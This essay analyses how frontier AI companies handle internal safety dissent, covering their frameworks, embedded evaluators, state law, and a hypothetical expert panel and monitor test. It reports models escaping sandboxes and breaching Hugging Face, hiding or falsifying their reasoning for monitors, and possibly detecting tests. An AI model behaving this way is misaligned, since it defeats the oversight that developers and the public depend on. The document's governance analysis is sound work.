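Each company has published a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards that different risks require before the company trains, uses or releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The group is not a technical authority, because executives responsible for revenue can reject its advice.

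OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European Union law, requires the company to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. If the risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model.

But OpenAI's framework leaves a lot to judgement. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Most of its tiers for loss of control, where people can't reliably direct or shut down a model, are still exploratory. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that it was. The Columbia board likewise wanted the burden of proof to be on showing safety rather than danger.

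OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's move away from nonprofit control. The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had formally requested delays twice. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than a clause in a policy, although the public does not know what the committee was worried about or whether any employee had raised it.

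The 2025 roles may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because its Astra model was close to the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI may have fewer people who know enough about these risks to challenge a decision.

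Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to the officer's post in 2024. Kaplan knew the technology but had little independence from the people building it.

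Anthropic replaced that version in 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company now publishes risk reports that explain why it went ahead with a model. If part of the reason is that the model adds little to the danger other companies are already creating, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. A second check is sensible here because any company in a race can tell itself that its rivals would do the same anyway.

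The trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, the trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. A company of the seven co-founders controls 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. The trust can therefore replace directors who ignore a danger, but this would be slow if a release were days away. The trust also comments in public, including at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026).

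The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* allows general release of a model that reaches a dangerous capability level only after a corporate governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the February 2025 version, Google named three internal councils that might approve its response to such a model. A body that must approve a release has more power on paper than OpenAI's advisory group, but the framework does not specify whether a senior executive can overrule it.

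### Reviews before a model moves on

In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by tightening its rules for training, testing and release, and set them out that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the document in detail.

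An OpenAI model now passes through research, internal deployment and external deployment. Moving to the next stage requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is not good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

The review before internal deployment is probably the most important, because it comes when the model leaves isolation and gains access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages and OpenAI's source code. A company that reviewed a model only before public release would already have been running it on its own systems for weeks or months.

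OpenAI has also built a faster way to halt a running job. On 20 September 2026 a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The system also stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This matters more than the faster cutoff, which does not shorten the time people take to decide.

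In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

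Anthropic's closest equivalent is its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which breaks its argument about misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make the test results look too good.

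Numbered claims let a dissenter challenge one claim without rebutting the whole report. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the risk assessment, and the report includes that review. Claude may well catch errors, but it is not an independent reviewer of whether models like it are trustworthy.

### How employees can object

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to a process that lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the report concerned the officer. The company also promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, investigate reports and tell the board about substantial breaches. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

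Anthropic's system for reporting policy breaches is good for catching a skipped test or a missing safeguard. It does much less for an engineer who agrees that Anthropic followed every step but thinks it misread the results, since that is not a breach. NRC inspectors have a similar problem when a hazard breaks no regulation, but they can still file a differing professional opinion (DPO).

OpenAI also has a channel for concerns about how it carries out its framework. Under the 2025 version, employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, although the company can withhold highly sensitive material. This access may help a dissenter more than a hotline would, because employees need to see a judgement before they can challenge it. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions escalation by employees only as one way OpenAI detects incidents.

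In September 2026 OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree, according to 日本時事新聞. The group, which only advises on releases, therefore decides whether the company publishes a disputed incident. The policy gives a worried employee a way to get a fact into the public record without going to a reporter, but it does not cover concerns about a model that has not yet done anything wrong.

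### What state law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

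The law also prohibits reprisal against employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the authorities or to a manager if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

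A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send each person who files a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

These duties fill some of the gaps in the companies' own policies and also apply to Google. But the company investigates itself, and its monthly status updates need not give a reasoned answer. The law is also unclear about the most common kind of technical disagreement. If an engineer thinks a model has a 2 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe and the company thinks the chance is 0.1 percent, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the engineer has identified a "specific and substantial" danger.

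Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors are usually better at finding a missing review than one that reached the wrong conclusion, so the audits will probably help people who report breaches more than people who dispute a forecast.

The table applies the five protections to an employee who objects to a release, based on the companies' frameworks and OpenAI's disclosure policy.

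| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to speak | Anonymous reports of policy breaches | Reports of breaches and concerns about the framework | No channel in its framework, but state law requires one |
| Independent review | Only for reports about the officer, which can go to a board member | None promised | None promised |
| Reasoned written answer | None promised | None promised to the employee, though OpenAI documents its reasons for accepting a risk | None promised |
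| Place in the record | The board hears of substantial breaches | Any employee can propose publishing an incident | None promised |
| Power to stop a decision | Executives, the board and, in some cases, the trust | Executives and the board committee | The governance body that reviews the safety case |

None of the three gives the objector power to stop a release, and neither does the NRC. The NRC differs more from them on independent review and reasoned answers, where it promises its staff much more.

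### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have moved faster on bringing in outsiders. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies, and described the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies had to approve the release of non-public information, but METR said that, except where noted, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

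METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own arguments. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report. They also got answers to more than two dozen questions. An internal review can be much more useful to an evaluator than the finished report because it may show which objections the company heard and rejected.

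In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

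| Organisation | What it will do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people will study for four months whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

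NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the access as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. The restrictions follow partly from the program's design, which gives each organisation the access its own study needs. A team can therefore examine one training run thoroughly and still miss a problem in the next.

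The terms on publication matter most for dissent. Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. OpenAI cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how much the redactions weaken its case.

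A stricter rule applies to what employees say in conversation. If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a test short, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

This rule is reasonable because an evaluator who published unverified complaints from staff would soon publish a false one, and staff might stop talking to evaluators. But it also means that an employee's disagreement can become public only if the company agrees or there is separate proof. Documents can often prove that a test was cut short, but they are less likely to prove that several senior researchers thought the model was too dangerous to use.

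Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings to both the company and the public. As the organisations describe them, none of the four agreements gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. Evaluators could still change a decision by showing executives something they had missed, or by publishing a report that would make a release embarrassing.

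### How far the experts disagree

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, so worried researchers may be over- or under-represented.

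Discussion may not resolve disagreements about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records on world events, put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by a factor of about 167, more than those of Hopenfeld and the NRC staff did over steam generator tubes.

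The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known before 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

Both studies predate the models that people inside the companies now worry about, and some of the forecasters may have changed their minds since. The forecasts were also about distant outcomes, while a release decision concerns one model in the next few weeks.

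*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reports, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. These models have been hard to contain or control in tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for human monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

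Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is also debate about whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first.

The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show what share of staff agree with them. But some of them have direct knowledge of the models, and in the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not deny the central claim. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company may hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model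 to allow more security work.

Anthropic is right about internal use, and its point exposes a weakness in the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mainly covers models deployed externally and applies to internal use only in some cases. If companies respond to staff concerns by releasing less, more of the risk will come from models the public cannot examine, and internal reviews and embedded evaluators will matter more.

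Six days after that report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The timing does not show that dissent caused the decision; Amodei had been arguing for a slower pace since at least September. Pausing general release also does not by itself limit how Anthropic's staff use the models.

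## Could these mechanisms work in AI companies where experts disagree?

An AI company could run a useful dissent process if people outside the dispute reviewed each objection within a few weeks. A technical authority could also work if it ruled only on narrow, testable requirements. Recording the range of expert opinion would be the hardest to copy, because AI risk has little of the kind of data that earthquake studies use. A company can sometimes find a decision that all the experts accept, even though these mechanisms would not settle their disagreement about the danger.

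Researchers who write about AI rules often borrow from nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this research, describes the work on domestic safety regulation as quite optimistic. It also lists some differences between AI and nuclear power: AI systems are hard to see into, private companies control them, and their safety goals can be ambiguous.

### Four experts and one limit

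In this hypothetical example, a company's safety framework forbids releasing a model if the chance of a disaster is above 1 percent. The framework defines a disaster as more than $1 billion of damage from one incident within a year of release. The model is an agent that works unattended on customers' computers. Four staff experts each estimate three probabilities and multiply them to get the chance of a disaster.

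| Expert | Model attempts something seriously harmful | Monitoring misses it | Damage then passes $1 billion | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 0.01% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 40% | 2% |
| D | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% |

A and B would release the model, and C and D would not. D's estimate is a thousand times A's. That gap is plausible, since the estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups differed by a factor of about 167, and individuals usually differ more than groups do.

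### Who would review an objection

Suppose the company decides to release and D files an objection. The most detailed proposal for handling it was written for a government project, not a company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what safeguards the US government would need if it took over the development of AI that matches or exceeds people in every field. One safeguard is a dissent channel modelled on the NRC's differing professional opinion (DPO). It would be open to employees and contractors, and it would have to resolve disagreements, not just report them to leaders. Members of the project's internal audit team could sit on the panel. As at the NRC, dissenters could use a surrogate and appeal.

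Hastings-Woodhouse describes the appeal as being against the panel's final decision, but an NRC panel only advises. A panel that could decide would have more power than the NRC's, and a company needs one more than the NRC does because the executive who would otherwise decide is also responsible for revenue.

These mechanisms may be hard to use in an AI company because few people there both understand the evidence and have no stake in the model. Internal auditors are independent of the team that built the model, but they know more about checking procedures than about judging whether a model hides its intentions. Even checks on procedure were rare until recently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their own safety frameworks.

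The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI could fill some of this gap, because they have access and are not on the staff. D could choose one of them as a reviewer, the company could choose a second reviewer from a team that had not worked on the model, and those two could choose a chair. The evaluators aren't neutral either, since they depend on the company for access and many probably took up the work because they were worried about AI. But their biases differ from those of the company's staff, so a mixed panel is better than one drawn entirely from either group.

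### A standard the company can rewrite

The framework's 1 percent limit seems to give D a written standard, but the framework doesn't specify whose estimate counts. The limit is the amount of risk the company will accept, and the dispute is about how much risk there is. A panel could still check whether the company documented how it reached its own figure, followed its usual method and answered D's reasons.

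The company can also change the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's policy, as it stood in 2025, let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that AI companies "kind of write their own rules." A nuclear plant's owner can't rewrite the NRC's rules, though the NRC can.

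A company can amend its framework and still give the panel a fixed standard for each decision if the panel judges each model by the version in force when its training began. Looser rules would apply only to later models, while stricter rules could take effect at once. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, so outsiders could see whether a company had loosened a rule just before a release that depended on the change.

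A company can still write weak rules before freezing them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that the federal government hold every large developer's framework to minimum standards that could never be lowered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* adds that funding for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean should come only from outside the industry. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment.

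The minimum standards are a good reply to the worry about amendment, but a rule that standards can never loosen is hard to apply when a different kind of standard is needed. Once steam generator tubes began to crack, the NRC needed a different kind of rule for them, and engineers disagreed about whether the new rule was weaker. If standards could never loosen, someone would have to judge which engineers were right.

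Government decisions don't always give a dissenter more to cite. ARI complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria." An employee who thought the government had wrongly cleared a model would have even less to cite than D does.

### Protecting the dissenter

Some employees who can't change a decision leave. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to it. Resigning in public can therefore be effective, but it ends the researcher's access to the evidence, and the company doesn't have to answer a former employee.

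Legal protection for people who stay is weaker than it seems. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the federal rule for government contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and that a danger is hard to prove when experts assess it so differently. SB 53 has the same weakness. If D sued after being dismissed, the company could call A and B to testify that the danger was negligible.

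Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A court would then ask whether D's view was reasonable, and C's presence on the staff would help show that it was. Critics could object that, with experts this divided, almost any alarming belief counts as reasonable. That is probably true, but the protection would place little burden on the company, which could not punish D but would not have to act on D's estimate.

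### Forty-two weeks

A review also has to finish while the answer still matters. Under the NRC's 2023 goals, a decision and an appeal could take 212 business days, or about 42 weeks, not counting the time to file the appeal.

AI models change a great deal in that time. One measure of their progress is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model with a 50 percent time horizon of ten hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert ten hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during reviews of different lengths if that pace continued.

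| Review | Length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| DPO decision under the March 2026 limit | 21 business days | 1.2 times |
| The same, with an appeal at the 77-day goal | 98 business days | 2.4 times |
| DPO decision and appeal under the 2023 goals | 212 business days | 6.5 times |
| Peck's dissent on Diablo Canyon, from filing to final answer | 417 calendar days | 14 times |

An answer to D after 42 weeks would concern a model that the company had probably replaced.

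The comparison overstates the problem in one way, because a longer time horizon on software tasks is not the same as more danger. Models did worse on the work in the METR update that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Some newer models are close to the standard METR wanted.

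Many objections also apply to later models. If D objects that the company tests its monitoring unrealistically, a slow, careful review would be worth having because the objection will apply to the next model too. A company could therefore run two review tracks, with a few weeks for objections to a particular release and several months for objections to a method. It would have to let a dissenter use both, since D might want an urgent answer about this model and a more thorough one about the method.

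### Faster reviews and what they give up

Every way of speeding up a review involves a tradeoff. In its 2023 directive, the NRC warned against a "schedule-driven process" that ignores how serious or complex an issue is.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by contacting one designated person, who would not interact with the model while on duty in case it manipulated them. The staff member might then have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within the hour. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Similarly, any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord that stops production.

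This gives up some protection against mistakes and sabotage. An employee who wanted to slow the project down could keep raising alarms, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that staff could instead only request a pause, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. An hour's halt delays work so little that many false alarms would be acceptable. But such a short halt suits an emergency in training better than D's objection, which concerns a forecast that nobody can settle in an hour.

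Another option is to use AI models as reviewers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests language models as panellists who estimate risks, partly because human panels are so slow. The NRC's NUREG-1150 study of five nuclear plants needed several hundred experts and took years. A panel of models could answer D the same day and leave a full record of its reasoning. But models that learned from similar text probably make similar errors, so ten may be little better than one. Their answers are also weak evidence if the dispute is about whether such models can be trusted. They would be more useful for finding the step on which A and D differ most than for deciding who is right.

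The company could also release the model with restrictions while the panel worked, much as the naval reactors program uses restrictions when engineers still disagree about an urgent fault. It might limit the model to a few hundred customers and require a person to approve every risky action. These restrictions would reduce revenue, and they would do little about a model that behaves well under supervision and badly afterwards, which is one of the things D might fear.

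### Who should hold technical authority

A technical authority would avoid the delay, because one engineer or office could refuse the release. But choosing the authority would settle the dispute before anyone had looked at the evidence, since the model would be released if the company appointed A or B but not if it appointed C or D. The executives making the appointment presumably know what each expert thinks.

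Expert disagreement is less of a problem in the naval program, because its engineers share a mature technology and decades of lessons about which limits matter, whereas AI researchers are split into different schools of thought.

Expertise is not a clear basis for choosing between the schools. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If familiarity makes people more worried, the company should appoint someone like D. But people who are already worried have more reason to study safety, so the same pattern would appear even if studying it taught them nothing about the size of the risk. Many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had strong records of predicting world events, and the company could just as well choose on that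 basis.

A board would spread the power more widely. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a board of technical experts would have to approve each stage of a model's development by a supermajority, and Congress would make its votes binding. The stages might include the start of training, internal use, and every grant of access to new systems or data. A, B, C and D would split evenly, so under a two-thirds rule the model would stay at its current stage.

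A supermajority puts the burden on the people who want to go ahead, which is an advantage when a mistake can't be reversed. But the company could still change the result through its appointments. If it added two members who shared A's view, four of six would vote to release, which is exactly two thirds. Fixed terms and having several bodies appoint members would make this harder.

### Authority over narrow requirements

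The authority would do better to set testable requirements, refuse releases that fail them, and control waivers than to estimate the chance of a disaster. One requirement could cover OpenAI's new system for stopping a training job when a model reaches the internet, because experts who disagree about the risk of human extinction can still agree on whether that system works.

In the example, the chance that monitoring misses a harmful attempt is the easiest of the three estimates to test. D puts it at 40 percent. D's total would fall to the 1 percent limit if the chance were 4 percent, because 50 percent of 4 percent of 50 percent is 1 percent. C's total would reach the limit at 12.5 percent, and A's and B's are already below it. A monitor that missed fewer than 4 percent of attempts would therefore put all four experts' totals under the limit, although D would still think the model fifty times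 as likely as A does to attempt something harmful.

The authority could require the company to show this before release. Testers would plant harmful attempts and count how many the monitor missed. If it missed none of 75, they could be 95 percent confident that its true miss rate was below 4 percent. The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from the naval program's accident record.

D might raise the serious objection that a capable model would hide its attempts better than the testers hide theirs. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Before any testing, the authority could ask D how much harder real attempts would be to catch. If D said that the monitor would miss real attempts four times as often, its miss rate in testing would have to be below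 1 percent, and showing that would take about 300 planted attempts with none missed. Agreeing on the figure in advance would make it hard for D to ask for a harder test if the monitor passed, or for the company to settle for an easier one if it failed.

If D said that no planted attempt could resemble a real one, the authority could still enforce the requirement, but this would not settle the disagreement, because D would learn nothing about the risk from a pass.

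A company may also present a passed test as proof that the model is safe. The authority's certificate should therefore list what the authority tested and which of the experts' concerns it left out. Choosing the requirements also takes judgement, and an authority run by someone like A would probably write fewer of them. But outsiders can criticise that choice more easily than an estimate of total risk, because they can read the list of requirements and point out what is missing.

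### Does AI risk have what earthquake studies have?

The SSHAC process can combine rival earthquake models partly because the experts already share a good deal.

| What the method uses | Earthquakes at a nuclear plant | Disasters from an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed quantity | The strength of shaking at the site | Definitions of catastrophe vary, from more than 50 deaths or injuries in SB 53 to more than a million deaths in some surveys |
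| Records of smaller events | Instrument records and geological evidence | A short list of incidents, often with few public details |
| A system that stays the same | Faults change little in thousands of years | New models every few months |
| A common calculation | A hazard curve for each model | Rival methods |

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to assess the last of these. It found no consensus on the best current method, although the European Union's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" methods. Nuclear risk analysis began with the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a severe accident down into failures of particular parts, gave each a probability and combined them. That assumes engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do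 this for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice. Experts therefore disagree about which scenarios to include as well as the numbers.

The invented example doesn't show this problem, because all four experts accept the same three steps. A real expert might say that a thief would steal the model and cause the disaster, a possibility that none of the columns covers.

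The objection is weakest for AI-assisted cyberattacks, because security researchers can divide an attack into steps and test models on some of them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a procedure with some of SSHAC's features. Each expert privately gives an estimate with written reasons, the group discusses its largest disagreements, and each expert then gives a revised estimate. But the organisers combine the final figures, whereas SSHAC evaluators judge which models the evidence supports.

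Early results show why someone should check experts' estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, than about probabilities. One expert apparently ignored the starting figure and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every test of a model's skill, easy or hard. A peer reviewer who read their reasons could have asked both experts to explain their estimates.

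Expert opinions can also be collected on a larger scale. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds late in 2025. The experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw one another's answers and could change their own. On average, they estimated a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations went on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

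The study gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for that figure. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and it narrows as more people answer, however much they disagree. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. For disputes that repeated rounds can't settle, they suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together.

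A company could therefore record the range of its experts' views today, but it could not yet defend the weights it gave those views as well as PG&E's evaluators could defend theirs, especially for loss of control.

### Two averages on opposite sides of the limit

If the company gives A, B, C and D equal weight, the arithmetic mean of their estimates is 3.0 percent, three times the limit. The geometric mean (the fourth root of the four numbers multiplied together) is 0.38 percent, well under the limit. The median is 1.05 percent, just over it. The company can therefore justify either decision by choosing which average to use after it has seen the numbers.

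The averages differ because each is sensitive to a different expert. D supplies 83 percent of the arithmetic mean. With four equal weights, any expert whose estimate is above 4 percent pushes that mean over the limit alone, which amounts to a veto. The geometric mean gives similar power to the least worried expert. If A said 0.0001 percent, the geometric mean would fall to 0.12 percent, and if A said zero, it would be zero. Even if D were certain of a disaster, the geometric mean would be only 0.67 percent and the company could release the model.

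That last result is absurd, which is a good reason not to average probabilities this way. Some forecasters use the geometric mean of the odds instead. This avoids the absurdity, because one expert's certainty would then decide the result, but it still gives 0.39 percent for the original four estimates.

The arithmetic mean is the better choice for comparing a risk with a limit. If the company thinks each expert has a one in four chance of being right, its own probability of disaster is the arithmetic mean of their estimates, 3.0 percent. Earthquake studies also use a weighted arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is reasonable when the experts have the same evidence and differ by accident, because their estimates are then noisy readings of one true number, and a single wild guess shouldn't dominate. But A and D differ because they hold different views about what the model is like.

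If the company uses the arithmetic mean, it must also decide whether to count D's estimate. Without D, the mean of the other three is 0.70 percent and the company can release the model. If A, B and C keep equal weights, D needs only about 3 percent of the total weight to bring the mean to the limit. To give D less than that, the company would have to be very confident that D was wrong. The company should choose the averaging rule and the grounds for excluding an expert before it asks for estimates, and an outsider should approve any exclusion.

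### What works without agreement

Some parts of these mechanisms, such as the duty to give written reasons, don't depend on the experts ever agreeing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a process in which an independent third party reviews a developer's safety case before a major decision. In the example, the safety case should include all four sets of estimates and explain why the company acted on some and not others. If it contained only the conclusion that the risk was below 1 percent, a reader wouldn't know that two of the four experts disagreed.

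Outside review is also useful when the reviewers can't say who is right. Cotra, who works at METR, argues that it is too early for outsiders to verify companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants outside investigators to produce evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so readers can form their own views. Publication also lets readers judge whether the investigators did a good job.

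In practice, companies limit what outside reviewers can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see.

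Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing anything more by having a second team with a different outlook examine the same evidence and write its own conclusions. Readers would have more reason to trust the result if the two teams agreed, and would at least learn that the evidence was open to dispute if they didn't.

A record of the estimates is useful later, even though one release proves little. If D is right, nine such releases in ten will end without a disaster. The chance of ten in a row without one is 35 percent if D is right and 99.9 percent if A is right, so that outcome would favour A by a factor of only about three.

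The separate steps are easier to check. D expects half of such models to attempt something harmful and the monitor to catch 60 percent of the attempts, so D expects the company to detect attempts by 30 percent of its models. A expects 0.9 percent. If the company detected no attempts by three models in a row, that would favour A about as much as ten releases without a disaster. A single detected attempt would favour D by a factor of 33. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends starting from expert judgement and revising it as evidence arrives. The company can do this only if it wrote down each expert's estimates for each step before the release.
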